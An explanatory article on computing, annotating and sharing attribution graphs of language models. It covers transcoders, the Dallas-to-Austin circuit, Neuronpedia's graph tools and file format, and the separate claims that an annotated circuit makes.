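# Annotating and Sharing Attribution Graphs of Language Models

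## Features, attribution graphs and the example used throughout

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a particular next word. Its nodes stand for words of the prompt, recognisable patterns of activity inside the model and candidate outputs, and its arrows show how strongly one node raised or lowered another's value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks from their internal workings, use these graphs to form hypotheses about mechanisms that can't be inferred from the output alone. A program computes the graph, and then a person, or lately another language model, annotates it by working out what the nodes respond to, grouping those that seem to do the same job and naming the groups.

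The stock example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that continues with "Austin" may have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised the link from Dallas to Austin after training on a similar sentence. The output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

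The usual kind of language model, a transformer, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, using thousands of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

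### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking for a single "Texas" neuron in a model tends to fail, for two reasons given in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced an open-source library for computing attribution graphs. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for many unrelated concepts. Neurons are also seldom at exactly zero, so it is hard to say when one is "on". The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

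This also makes it harder to trace a chain of steps. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a recognisable concept is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how one concept affects another through an MLP layer therefore either produces an unmanageably large circuit or fails to separate what holds for a particular input from what holds in general.

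Two papers from 2026 weaken the case against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. They scored every neuron for its contribution to this choice, then set all but the top scorers to their average activation. The model's preference for the right verb form was nearly intact with only about 200 neurons left unchanged. Earlier comparisons had used the output vector of the MLP layer instead of the activations of the neurons inside it, which makes circuits about a hundred times larger.

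A small circuit may still be hard to read, though. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested readability on Gemma 3 4B. They found that neurons are about as readable as learned features when judged only by the inputs that activate them most strongly. Neurons do noticeably worse over the full range of activations, so the old complaint that they are hard to read still applies, but mainly to their weaker activations.

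### What a sparse dictionary does

The standard remedy is to train a second, much wider network that re-expresses the model's activity in units which are mostly off. This is a sparse dictionary. It takes a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers from one place in the model and tries to produce the vector $h'$ found at some target place:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

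The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant, and applies a function $f$ that never returns a negative number and sets most entries to zero. The result $z$ has $n$ entries, where $n$ is often 32 times $d$ or more. Each entry is a feature, and its value on a given token is the feature's activation. The second equation is the decoder. Each feature has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction $\tilde{h}'$ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training pushes $\tilde{h}'$ towards the true $h'$ while keeping the number of active features small, and it does not change the language model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) mentions training runs of up to billions of tokens, for transcoders with 163,840 features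 each.

To find out what a feature means, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is most active. They also collect the output tokens that the feature promotes most. Someone then uses these passages and tokens to write a feature label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

Dictionaries differ in what they read and what they reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same vector it was given, so it describes a state of the model. A per-layer transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. It therefore imitates a computation, and can stand in for the MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder goes further: each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but has separate decoder directions for the MLP output of that layer and of every layer after it. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues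 (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set out the method for attribution graphs, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all features at that layer or below:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in a graph. Models often amplify the same information in successive layers, which per-layer transcoders represent as a string of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues got a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row from per-layer transcoders, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. On a similar capital-analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders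 and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. But this merging can hide steps in the computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph cannot show that, so it misrepresents the original model if the model really works this way. Cross-layer transcoders also need far more decoder weights for the same number of features, and many of the public graphs use per-layer ones.

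Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders with the MLPs they imitate to see how much of what transcoders learn is new structure and how much reproduces neurons. They looked for features whose encoder and decoder directions nearly match those of a single neuron. In late layers, such features are a minority of the dictionary but account for roughly half of all feature activity, often more. The other features vary more from one training run to the next, but they do respond to things that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked the text that activated each one most. The feature was firing on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Transcoders therefore still have an advantage for fine-grained concepts, but it is narrower than it seemed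 in 2025.

### How the graph is computed

A replacement model is the original language model with each layer's MLP output replaced by a transcoder's reconstruction of it. When run on its own, it matches the original only moderately well. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model using their largest cross-layer transcoder, and its top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

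To study a single prompt, they therefore adjust the copy so that its activations and outputs on that prompt match the original model's exactly. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position, and add each difference back to the reconstruction as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from the original run. The result is a local replacement model.

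Why freeze anything? An attention layer writes to each position a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, and the weights, which make up the attention pattern, themselves depend on the activations. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. In both cases, doubling an input does not simply double its effect, so there is no single number that says how much one feature contributed to another. If the attention weights are constants, attention becomes an ordinary weighted sum. If the denominator is a constant, normalisation becomes multiplication by a fixed number. The MLPs would be the remaining obstacle, but the transcoder has taken their place: a feature's output goes into the residual stream by addition and reaches the encoder of a later feature through fixed linear maps alone. (Arora and colleagues, who work with raw neurons and have no transcoder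 to bridge the MLP, have to freeze part of the neurons' own nonlinearity too.)

The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and through frozen attention. This is the weight of the edge, and it counts only the direct effect, with no other feature in between. The edges into $t$ add up exactly to the input that $t$ receives before its activation function, apart from any constant bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature. Its edge is 2.0. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5, an unexplained remainder adds 0.3 and everything else subtracts 0.8, then "say Austin" receives exactly 3.0.

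To get these numbers the program works backwards. It starts from the encoder direction of one target and runs one backward pass through the model, blocking the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. That gives the sensitivity of the target to every earlier point in the residual stream. Multiplying by each source's decoder direction and activation yields all the edges into that target at once. For a source $s$ in a per-layer transcoder the calculation is

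$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, e_t$$

with $d_s$ the decoder direction of the source, $e_t$ the encoder direction of the target, and $J_{s\to t}$ the matrix that the backward pass applies. For a cross-layer transcoder one sums over the layers that the source writes to before the target. The program repeats this for each output and each active feature, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of features. Older methods switched features off one at a time, at a full forward pass each, or estimated their effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate.

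The finished graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, outputs and error nodes. A feature that is active at two positions appears as two nodes. Hanna and colleagues use the ten most likely next tokens as outputs, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, which is the constant added back earlier. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and no one can label it. This is tolerable on ordinary prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt in scrambled capitals that asked for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. In an August 2025 post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error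 nodes block the important circuits "in many cases".

This exactness holds only for the local replacement model and a single prompt. Changing a word in the prompt changes the attention weights, the denominators and the set of active features. The same post compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, because the graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Altering the "Texas" feature in the original model might also shift attention, which the edge does not take into account.

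Freezing attention also means that the graph cannot explain why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this. The group OpenMOSS has made some progress on this problem by extending the method with sparse features for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can now compute such graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's demonstration uses the Dallas prompt.

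### The Dallas prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) introduced the example with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", again with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features, which raise the scores of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both feed a group labelled "say Austin", which promotes the output "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

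The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two seemingly competing explanations are therefore both partly true, because the model takes the two steps and also uses the shortcut. An annotation that records only the path through Texas omits the direct edges.

The path also appears in other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe it, shortcuts included, in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the wording "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Arora and colleagues recovered a similar circuit from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, where small sets of neurons link a city to its state. This is decent evidence that the two-step route is not specific to one model or one kind of dictionary, though everyone after the first group knew what to look for. The wording also varies. The graph on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page uses per-layer transcoders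 for Gemma-2-2B and begins with "Fact:", which other authors omit. Strictly speaking, these are different graphs, since each belongs to one string of tokens, one model and one dictionary.

### Why someone still has to read it

Diagrams with four or five labelled boxes, like the one just described, take a lot of work to produce. In Anthropic's dictionaries, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position. At that rate, an eleven-token prompt has over a thousand feature nodes, and even short prompts can have millions of edges. Pruning the nodes with the least influence on the output makes the graph much smaller, but how much remains depends on the threshold. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) kept 42 features for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B at a strict setting. At a looser setting, on a varied set of prompts, their graphs had about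 585 features.

An annotator also has to sort the surviving nodes into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to text about law and government in Texas. That description is accurate for the feature by itself, but only the state matters in the Dallas graph, so the annotator has to judge which part of the feature's meaning is relevant. Sometimes no single feature covers the concept a reader has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the same model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, so an annotator has to gather several of them into a named group, called a supernode, to refer to the whole concept.

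Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that a trained eye can spot a graph's key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is "usually clear within 1–2 hours", with validation taking additional time. These times describe cases where the method works, and they estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Patel and colleagues cite the same paper for their figure of one to two researcher-hours per fully annotated graph, so theirs is not an independent estimate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, quotes about two hours for an experienced person, from a Neuronpedia video. These are all practitioners' impressions, not results of timed trials, and newcomers are likely to be slower. The LessWrong post reports that going through the Dallas graph by hand with printed activations took several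 days.

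## The 2025 release and how graphs are published

Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs in March 2025. Readers could explore finished graphs in a viewer that Ameisen and colleagues had built, but they had no practical way to make new ones. The papers studied Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders cannot read, and nobody had released code for computing the graphs on other models when Hanna and colleagues began work on circuit-tracer.

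The code came out on 29 May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced both the library and an interface on Neuronpedia, where people can produce a graph without programming. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the interface. Google DeepMind had already trained the transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, the first model on the site, for its earlier Gemma Scope project.

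Anthropic's researchers published worked examples of multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They also published graphs they hadn't yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them, so some of the public graphs had no annotations when they were published.

Neuronpedia added the missing functions over the following months. By 13 June, when its founder described the new tools, users could upload graphs made elsewhere (Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). On 6 August, the site added a second model, Qwen3-4B, and let users steer features from the graph page (Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Until then, anyone who had annotated a graph on the site had to switch to the library to test it. Qwen3-4B was more restricted at first, with a maximum of 64 tokens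 per prompt and no steering.

Neuronpedia's next update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (November 2025), added steering for Qwen3-4B and a "Remix" button. The button lets visitors edit the prompt of an existing graph, including someone else's, and generate a new graph from it. For Gemma-2-2B, visitors can also switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders to see how much the graph depends on the choice of transcoder. Users can now include a graph's labels when they download it.

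### Ways to put a graph online

Generating a graph on the site takes a few seconds. The user picks a model, types a prompt and clicks "Generate Graph". Each graph gets its own web address, which people use to share it. The address also includes any pinned and grouped nodes, so two people can share competing annotations of the same graph through different links.

For larger batches, a researcher can generate graphs from a notebook with one line of Python or call Neuronpedia's API (the interface through which other programs use the site). Some API calls require a key, which comes with a free account. Neuronpedia caps the number of requests, though Lin offered to raise the cap for researchers at no charge.

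People can also run circuit-tracer on their own hardware or on Google Colab, which provides graphics processors. Colab's free tier is enough for Gemma-2-2B, while the larger models need a card with up to 40 GB of memory. Running it this way gives access to everything in the library, but not to Neuronpedia's machine-written labels or its tools for saving and sharing. Users have to upload these graphs to publish them on Neuronpedia.

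Users can also upload graphs made without circuit-tracer. Two early examples were a GPT2-Small graph from researchers at Goofire, an interpretability company, and a graph of the four-layer model Gelu-4L from the research group EleutherAI. Each group used its own software to compute its graph. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, the uploader must create an entry for the model if the site doesn't already have one. The uploader then supplies the activating passages and promoted tokens for each feature, either from Neuronpedia's feature pages or from the uploader's own server. If that server goes offline, readers can still see the labels but can no longer check them against the passages.

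### Linked graphs and listed graphs

Anyone with a graph's link can open it, but visitors without a link have to start from a menu that leaves out most graphs. In June 2025 the public menus contained the Gemma-2-2B graphs from the circuit-tracer repository, with their annotated subgraphs, and the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper. Lin invited people to email or message on Slack if they wanted their own graph featured. A 2025 version of the graph page, which runs on the library by Hanna and colleagues, has two filters for this menu, "Featured" and "Mine", and shows the creator's user name beside the graph.

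Lin gave no criteria for featuring a graph, and neither the upload instructions nor Neuronpedia's posts on its graph tools describe any review of a graph's content, before or after publication. "Featured" therefore does not necessarily mean that an expert has checked the annotation. The only check they describe is of the file format, by a program called a validator that reports errors and missing fields. It accepts any text as a label, so a file that labels every Texas feature "Ohio" would pass. The creator's name, a description of the graph and the settings used to compute it are optional.

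Neuronpedia sometimes warns readers about unproven work. In April 2026 it asked them to "exercise caution" with its material on an experimental OpenAI model, because no one had fully validated it. That notice covers a whole release, but individual graphs don't seem to have similar warnings, so readers have to judge for themselves how far to trust an annotation. The graphs from Anthropic's paper come with a published account of the experiments behind them, while a graph shared only as a link may not have been tested at all.

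Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million individual features by the wording of their labels, and once someone labels a feature, the label appears in every later graph that contains it. The name someone gives to a group of features stays with one saved subgraph or link, so another annotator working on a similar prompt may never see it.

### How many graphs there are

Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the launch. The multi-lab report of 6 August gave a total of over 7,000. The average rate therefore fell from more than 300 graphs a day in the first two weeks to around 40 a day afterwards, as one would expect once initial curiosity had passed. Neuronpedia's update posts of November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 contain no newer total.

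These figures are weak evidence of how much people annotate. Each generated graph counts once, whether its creator glances at it and leaves or spends two hours naming and grouping its nodes. Neuronpedia also reported a record 100,000 API calls in one day in June 2025, but that total covers the whole site, most of which is unrelated to graphs.

### The multi-lab report

The August report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, has 18 authors from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues split it into separately authored sections on what the graphs had revealed about models, how to build transcoders and what to try next. The largest shared task was comparing transcoders. Four teams divided up eleven types of transcoder and trained and benchmarked them on several models. Lin thought this work would have been slower and more burdensome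 for a single team.

The choice of transcoder matters to an annotator because it affects how much of the output comes from error nodes, which no one can label. The teams compared designs mainly on GPT-2, using 260 prompts and the replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored best, even against per-layer ones with the same number of parameters. The gap was not large, so the many public graphs that use per-layer transcoders should still be useful.

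The teams also found that a dictionary can get better at its training task without giving a better graph. When they added a skip connection, a direct linear route from a transcoder's input to its output that bypasses the sparse features, reconstruction error on GPT-2 fell but the replacement score did not improve. They also fine-tuned one set of transcoders to keep the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

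It is still unclear whether skip connections are worth having. They gave a net advantage on Llama 3.2 1B, and the December 2025 post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls them "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for attribution graphs. But their value may depend on the model or the measure used.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that other groups had reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings. The graphs generally gave sensible causal pictures, though they had some gaps and some parts that couldn't be interpreted. The report is not quite independent, since several people who wrote the original papers also worked on it and Anthropic had spent considerable time helping the other groups implement the method. But EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code, so the results don't depend on one piece of software.

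The mechanisms in small models were often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and sometimes odd. Goodfire gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help with the task. An earlier study of the same behaviour, using different methods, had described the mechanism somewhat differently. Goodfire's researchers attributed the difference largely to how selective transcoder features are, and suggested studying graphs for many starting years together.

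Addition raises a more serious problem. Earlier research had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show no helix, only features that act like entries in a lookup table, each responding to a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. An annotator could therefore label every node in such a graph correctly and still miss the original model's algorithm.

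The authors saw graphs as only one source of hypotheses and thought that observing how a model behaves on well-chosen prompts could sometimes be enough. Still, they thought the existing tools could answer many important questions, and they wanted the field to spend more of its effort using them.

They listed annotation among their open problems. They asked whether grouping nodes and finding key pathways could be made more systematic or even automatic, how well language models can interpret a graph, and whether graphs from several prompts could be merged. They also proposed measuring how long researchers take to find a correct, validated explanation for a newly observed behaviour. These timings would be a better guide to the effort annotation takes than the practitioners' impressions available so far.

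### Models and tools in 2026

The main obstacle to tracing more models is a shortage of trained transcoders. A graph generally needs one for every layer, and training them takes a lot of computing resources. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that storing the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes, although some training methods avoid storing them all. Most people therefore depend on transcoders that others have published.

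Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which includes a large new set of transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, on 19 December 2025. A month later, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia could generate Gemma 3 graphs. Version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer also removed the restriction to a fixed list of architectures. It can work with any model in the open-source library Transformers, but the user has to write a short mapping and find or train the transcoders.

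| Model | Graphs on Neuronpedia announced | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | May 2025 | Per-layer, with a cross-layer alternative |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2 transcoders |
| Qwen3-1.7B | April 2026 | Transcoders plus attention features |

The choice of models is wider off the site. Another developer publishes a package based on a copy of Hanna and colleagues' library code. Version 0.5.0 of that package lists transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

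Labels for single features exist for much larger models than attribution graphs do. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, for example, the model's features came from one sparse autoencoder at layer 50. That is enough to label the features active at that layer and steer the model with them, but not to trace how features in one layer produce those in the next. The site's long list of models, which by November 2026 included several from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, therefore contains some that have no attribution graphs.

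The fourth row of the table is the OpenMOSS extension, which *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced in April 2026. Its graphs show attention features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. The upload format now also has fields for attention features, so groups with their own software can publish graphs that contain them.

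Circuit tracing has received less attention since then. The later posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lead with other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, and a tool for browsing attention heads. But the graph tools haven't been abandoned. In July 2026 Neuronpedia thanked Hanna for keeping circuit-tracer up to date, and in November its home page still listed Circuit Tracer as a featured release.

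Outsiders have started to build on the published graphs. Michael J. Kenney wrote Circuit-Motifs, a program that loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and uses a technique from systems biology to look for small recurring wiring patterns. He needed only the graph files, not access to the models or the transcoders.

Neuronpedia opened the Interpretability Explorer in April 2026 to help people find work like this. It is a map of tools, papers, datasets and replications, arranged by topic. Lin and colleagues explained that, with current AI models, building an interpretability tool may take only a few dollars and a good prompt, but the results are scattered and hard to find. Anyone can add an entry, and the site's editors organise the collection. The Explorer still had a beta label in late November 2026.

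The same post featured MechInterp-Replication, Zach Goldfine's framework for repeating published interpretability experiments on other models and vetting the results. A user can ask a coding agent to replicate a paper and submit the results to a shared repository, and Neuronpedia plans to list these replications in the Explorer. This is closer to peer review than anything Neuronpedia describes for graphs. However, Goldfine's first attempt did not involve annotated circuits. It was a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts.

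## What an annotated graph records and what it claims

To replicate an annotated graph, someone first has to work out what the annotator is claiming. The labels, the groups and the choice of nodes each express part of the claim, which the annotator may never write out in a sentence. The Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues annotated with circuit-tracer is a useful example because the link in their paper lists every node they picked.

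### From a click to a shared link

The interface has four panes, one of which shows the pruned graph. An annotator starts by clicking a node there, for instance feature 15589 of layer 20 on the word "Dallas". A second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes most to. A third shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and its current label. After reading the passages, the annotator can click "Edit" and type a better label.

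If the node seems to matter, the annotator pins it by holding Ctrl (Cmd on a Mac) and clicking, according to the documentation for the library by Hanna and colleagues. The node then appears in the fourth pane, which shows the subgraph of pinned nodes and the edges between them. To group nodes, the annotator holds G and clicks each one, then clicks the text below the group to name it. Holding G and clicking a small x undoes the grouping. Finally, the annotator copies the page's address or uses the Save button, which Lin describes as a way to store a subgraph and load it later.

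All the arrows come from edges that the program has already computed, so the annotator shapes the picture only by choosing nodes and deciding how to group them.

The Dallas link pins 26 nodes: three words of the prompt, the output "Austin" and 22 feature nodes. Nineteen of the feature nodes belong to five named groups.

| Name of the group | Word it sits on | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
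| capital | "capital" | 5 | 1 to 15 |
| state | "state" | 2 | 0 and 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4 to 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18 and 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7 to 21 |

This is messier than the usual account of the prompt. One group is for prepositions before place names, which aren't part of that account, and there is no group for "say Austin". The other three feature nodes are on "is" and have no group or name, so a reader has to click on each one to learn what it does. One of them is feature 15589 again. Hanna and colleagues put it in the Texas group on "Dallas" but not on "is", and the link includes no explanation.

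### What a supernode is

Ameisen and colleagues group features into a supernode when they "share a facet relevant to their role on the prompt". In their example, an 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this completion. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit.

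A supernode therefore reflects a judgement about one prompt. If capitalisation affected the answer, the same three features might belong in separate groups. The members of a supernode are nodes rather than features, so feature 15589 can be in a group on one word and outside it on another.

Ameisen and colleagues group features by the text that activates them, the tokens they promote or the edges they share, depending on the point they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. But these features may have little in common outside the prompt. For example, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

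### What the file contains

Neuronpedia accepts a graph as a file in JSON, a text format that arranges data in named fields. It publishes a schema that lists the fields and the kind of value each one takes. Every file must have four parts: `metadata`, `nodes`, `links` and `qParams`.

The `metadata` part must give the model, the prompt, the prompt's tokens and a short name for the graph. The optional fields include the creator, meaning whoever generated the graph (not necessarily the person who annotated it), and the generator, meaning the software and its version. The settings include the maximum number of output and feature nodes and separate pruning thresholds for nodes and edges. These settings are for information only, and uploaders can add their own.

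Each entry in `nodes` has an identifier such as `21_5943_10`, which stands for layer 21, feature 5943 and token position 10. The start-of-text marker takes position 0, so position 10 in the Dallas prompt is the word "is". The identifier for a prompt token has an E instead of a layer, and its middle number is the token's index in the model's vocabulary, so "Dallas" is `E_26865_9`. Each entry in `links` gives a source, a target and the weight of the edge between them.

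A node also has a separate `feature` field, which holds a single number. Feature 14110 exists in every layer of a dictionary with 16,384 features per layer, so that number alone doesn't identify a feature. For graphs that use Neuronpedia's feature pages, uploaders have to combine the layer $\ell$ and the index $i$ with the Cantor pairing formula, which gives every such pair its own whole number:

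$$p(\ell, i) = \frac{(\ell+i)(\ell+i+1)}{2} + i$$

For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 14110 of layer 20 "say 8". The sum $\ell+i$ is 14,130, and $14{,}130 \times 14{,}131 / 2$ is 99,835,515. Adding the feature index, 14,110, gives 99,849,625. To reverse the calculation, a program finds the largest $s$ for which $s(s+1)/2$ is no greater than this number. Here $s$ is 14,130. Subtracting $s(s+1)/2$ from the number gives the feature index, 14,110, and subtracting the index from $s$ gives the layer, 20.

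Forgetting this step can cause an error that is easy to miss. Suppose an uploader enters feature 253 of layer 0 as 253 instead of 32,384. The value 253 decodes to feature 0 of layer 22, which also exists in Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia could then show the passages for the wrong feature, and an annotator would label the node based on them.

### Where the annotation is stored

The `qParams` part saves the subgraph's state: the pinned identifiers in `pinnedIds`, the groups in `supernodes`, and details such as the node the user last clicked. The schema requires only that `supernodes` be a list. In the Dallas link, each group is a list that starts with the group's name, as in `["state", "6_4012_7", "0_13727_7"]`. A script can therefore read the groups from a link and use them as targets for an intervention.

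It is less obvious where an annotator's own labels for single features are stored. Each feature has a default label on its own page, but every node in an uploaded file must also have a `clerp` field, which holds the uploader's label for that node in that graph. Hanna and colleagues write that the address contains all the information about a circuit, but their Dallas link has no labels for single nodes, and the schema lists no field for them in `qParams`. Uploaders should therefore put their labels in `clerp`. Anyone who edits labels on the site should open the link in a signed-out browser to check that the new labels appear.

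The link contains the graph's short name rather than the graph itself, so it works only as long as Neuronpedia keeps the graph. It also sets how much of the graph a visitor sees at first. The Dallas link uses a pruning threshold of 0.6 instead of the library's default of 0.8, so it hides some nodes that the default would show.

The schema has no field for the author of a grouping, the author's confidence in it, rival annotations or the results of interventions. Each file can hold only one saved subgraph. An uploader could add a "confidence" field without failing validation, since JSON schemas allow extra fields by default, but other programs wouldn't look for it. For now, the best place for such notes is the graph's optional description.

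The lack of a field for interventions already causes a problem with the Dallas graph. Hanna and colleagues say they traced the prompt with cross-layer transcoders and then changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But the graph they link to uses per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, and the chart of the intervention is headed with a different wording of the prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The mismatch may be harmless, since the two-step route appears with both wordings. Still, a reader who starts from the graph can't tell whether anyone has tested these particular groups. The problem extends beyond this example, since machine-written feature labels often lack any validation by intervention, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

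Unlike the Dallas graph, newer graphs that include attention features can record which pairs of features made each attention feature attend from one position to another. The file can list these pairs with a number for each one's contribution. Neuronpedia shows them in a panel beside the graph, so an annotator who looks only at the arrows can miss them.

### Five claims in one picture

A circuit hypothesis is the claim that an annotated subgraph describes how the model produced its output. It combines five claims that can fail separately.

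| Claim | In the Dallas graph | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The label gives the feature's meaning | Feature 15589 of layer 20 responds to Texas | The feature is often strongly active on text that has nothing to do with Texas |
| Grouped features share a role | Six features on "Dallas" all represent Texas | Suppressing one member affects later features differently from suppressing the others |
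| Influence runs along the drawn path | The Texas features make "Austin" more likely | Suppressing them in the original model leaves "Austin" just as likely |
| Little of importance is missing | The pinned nodes account for most of the answer | Something outside the subgraph turns out to matter as much as the path |
| The account holds beyond this prompt | The model also identifies the state first for other cities | For many other cities, it answers correctly without using features for the state |

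A circuit can be wrong in more ways than a label for a single feature. The label involves only the first of these claims, while the circuit involves all five and requires several labels to be right at once.

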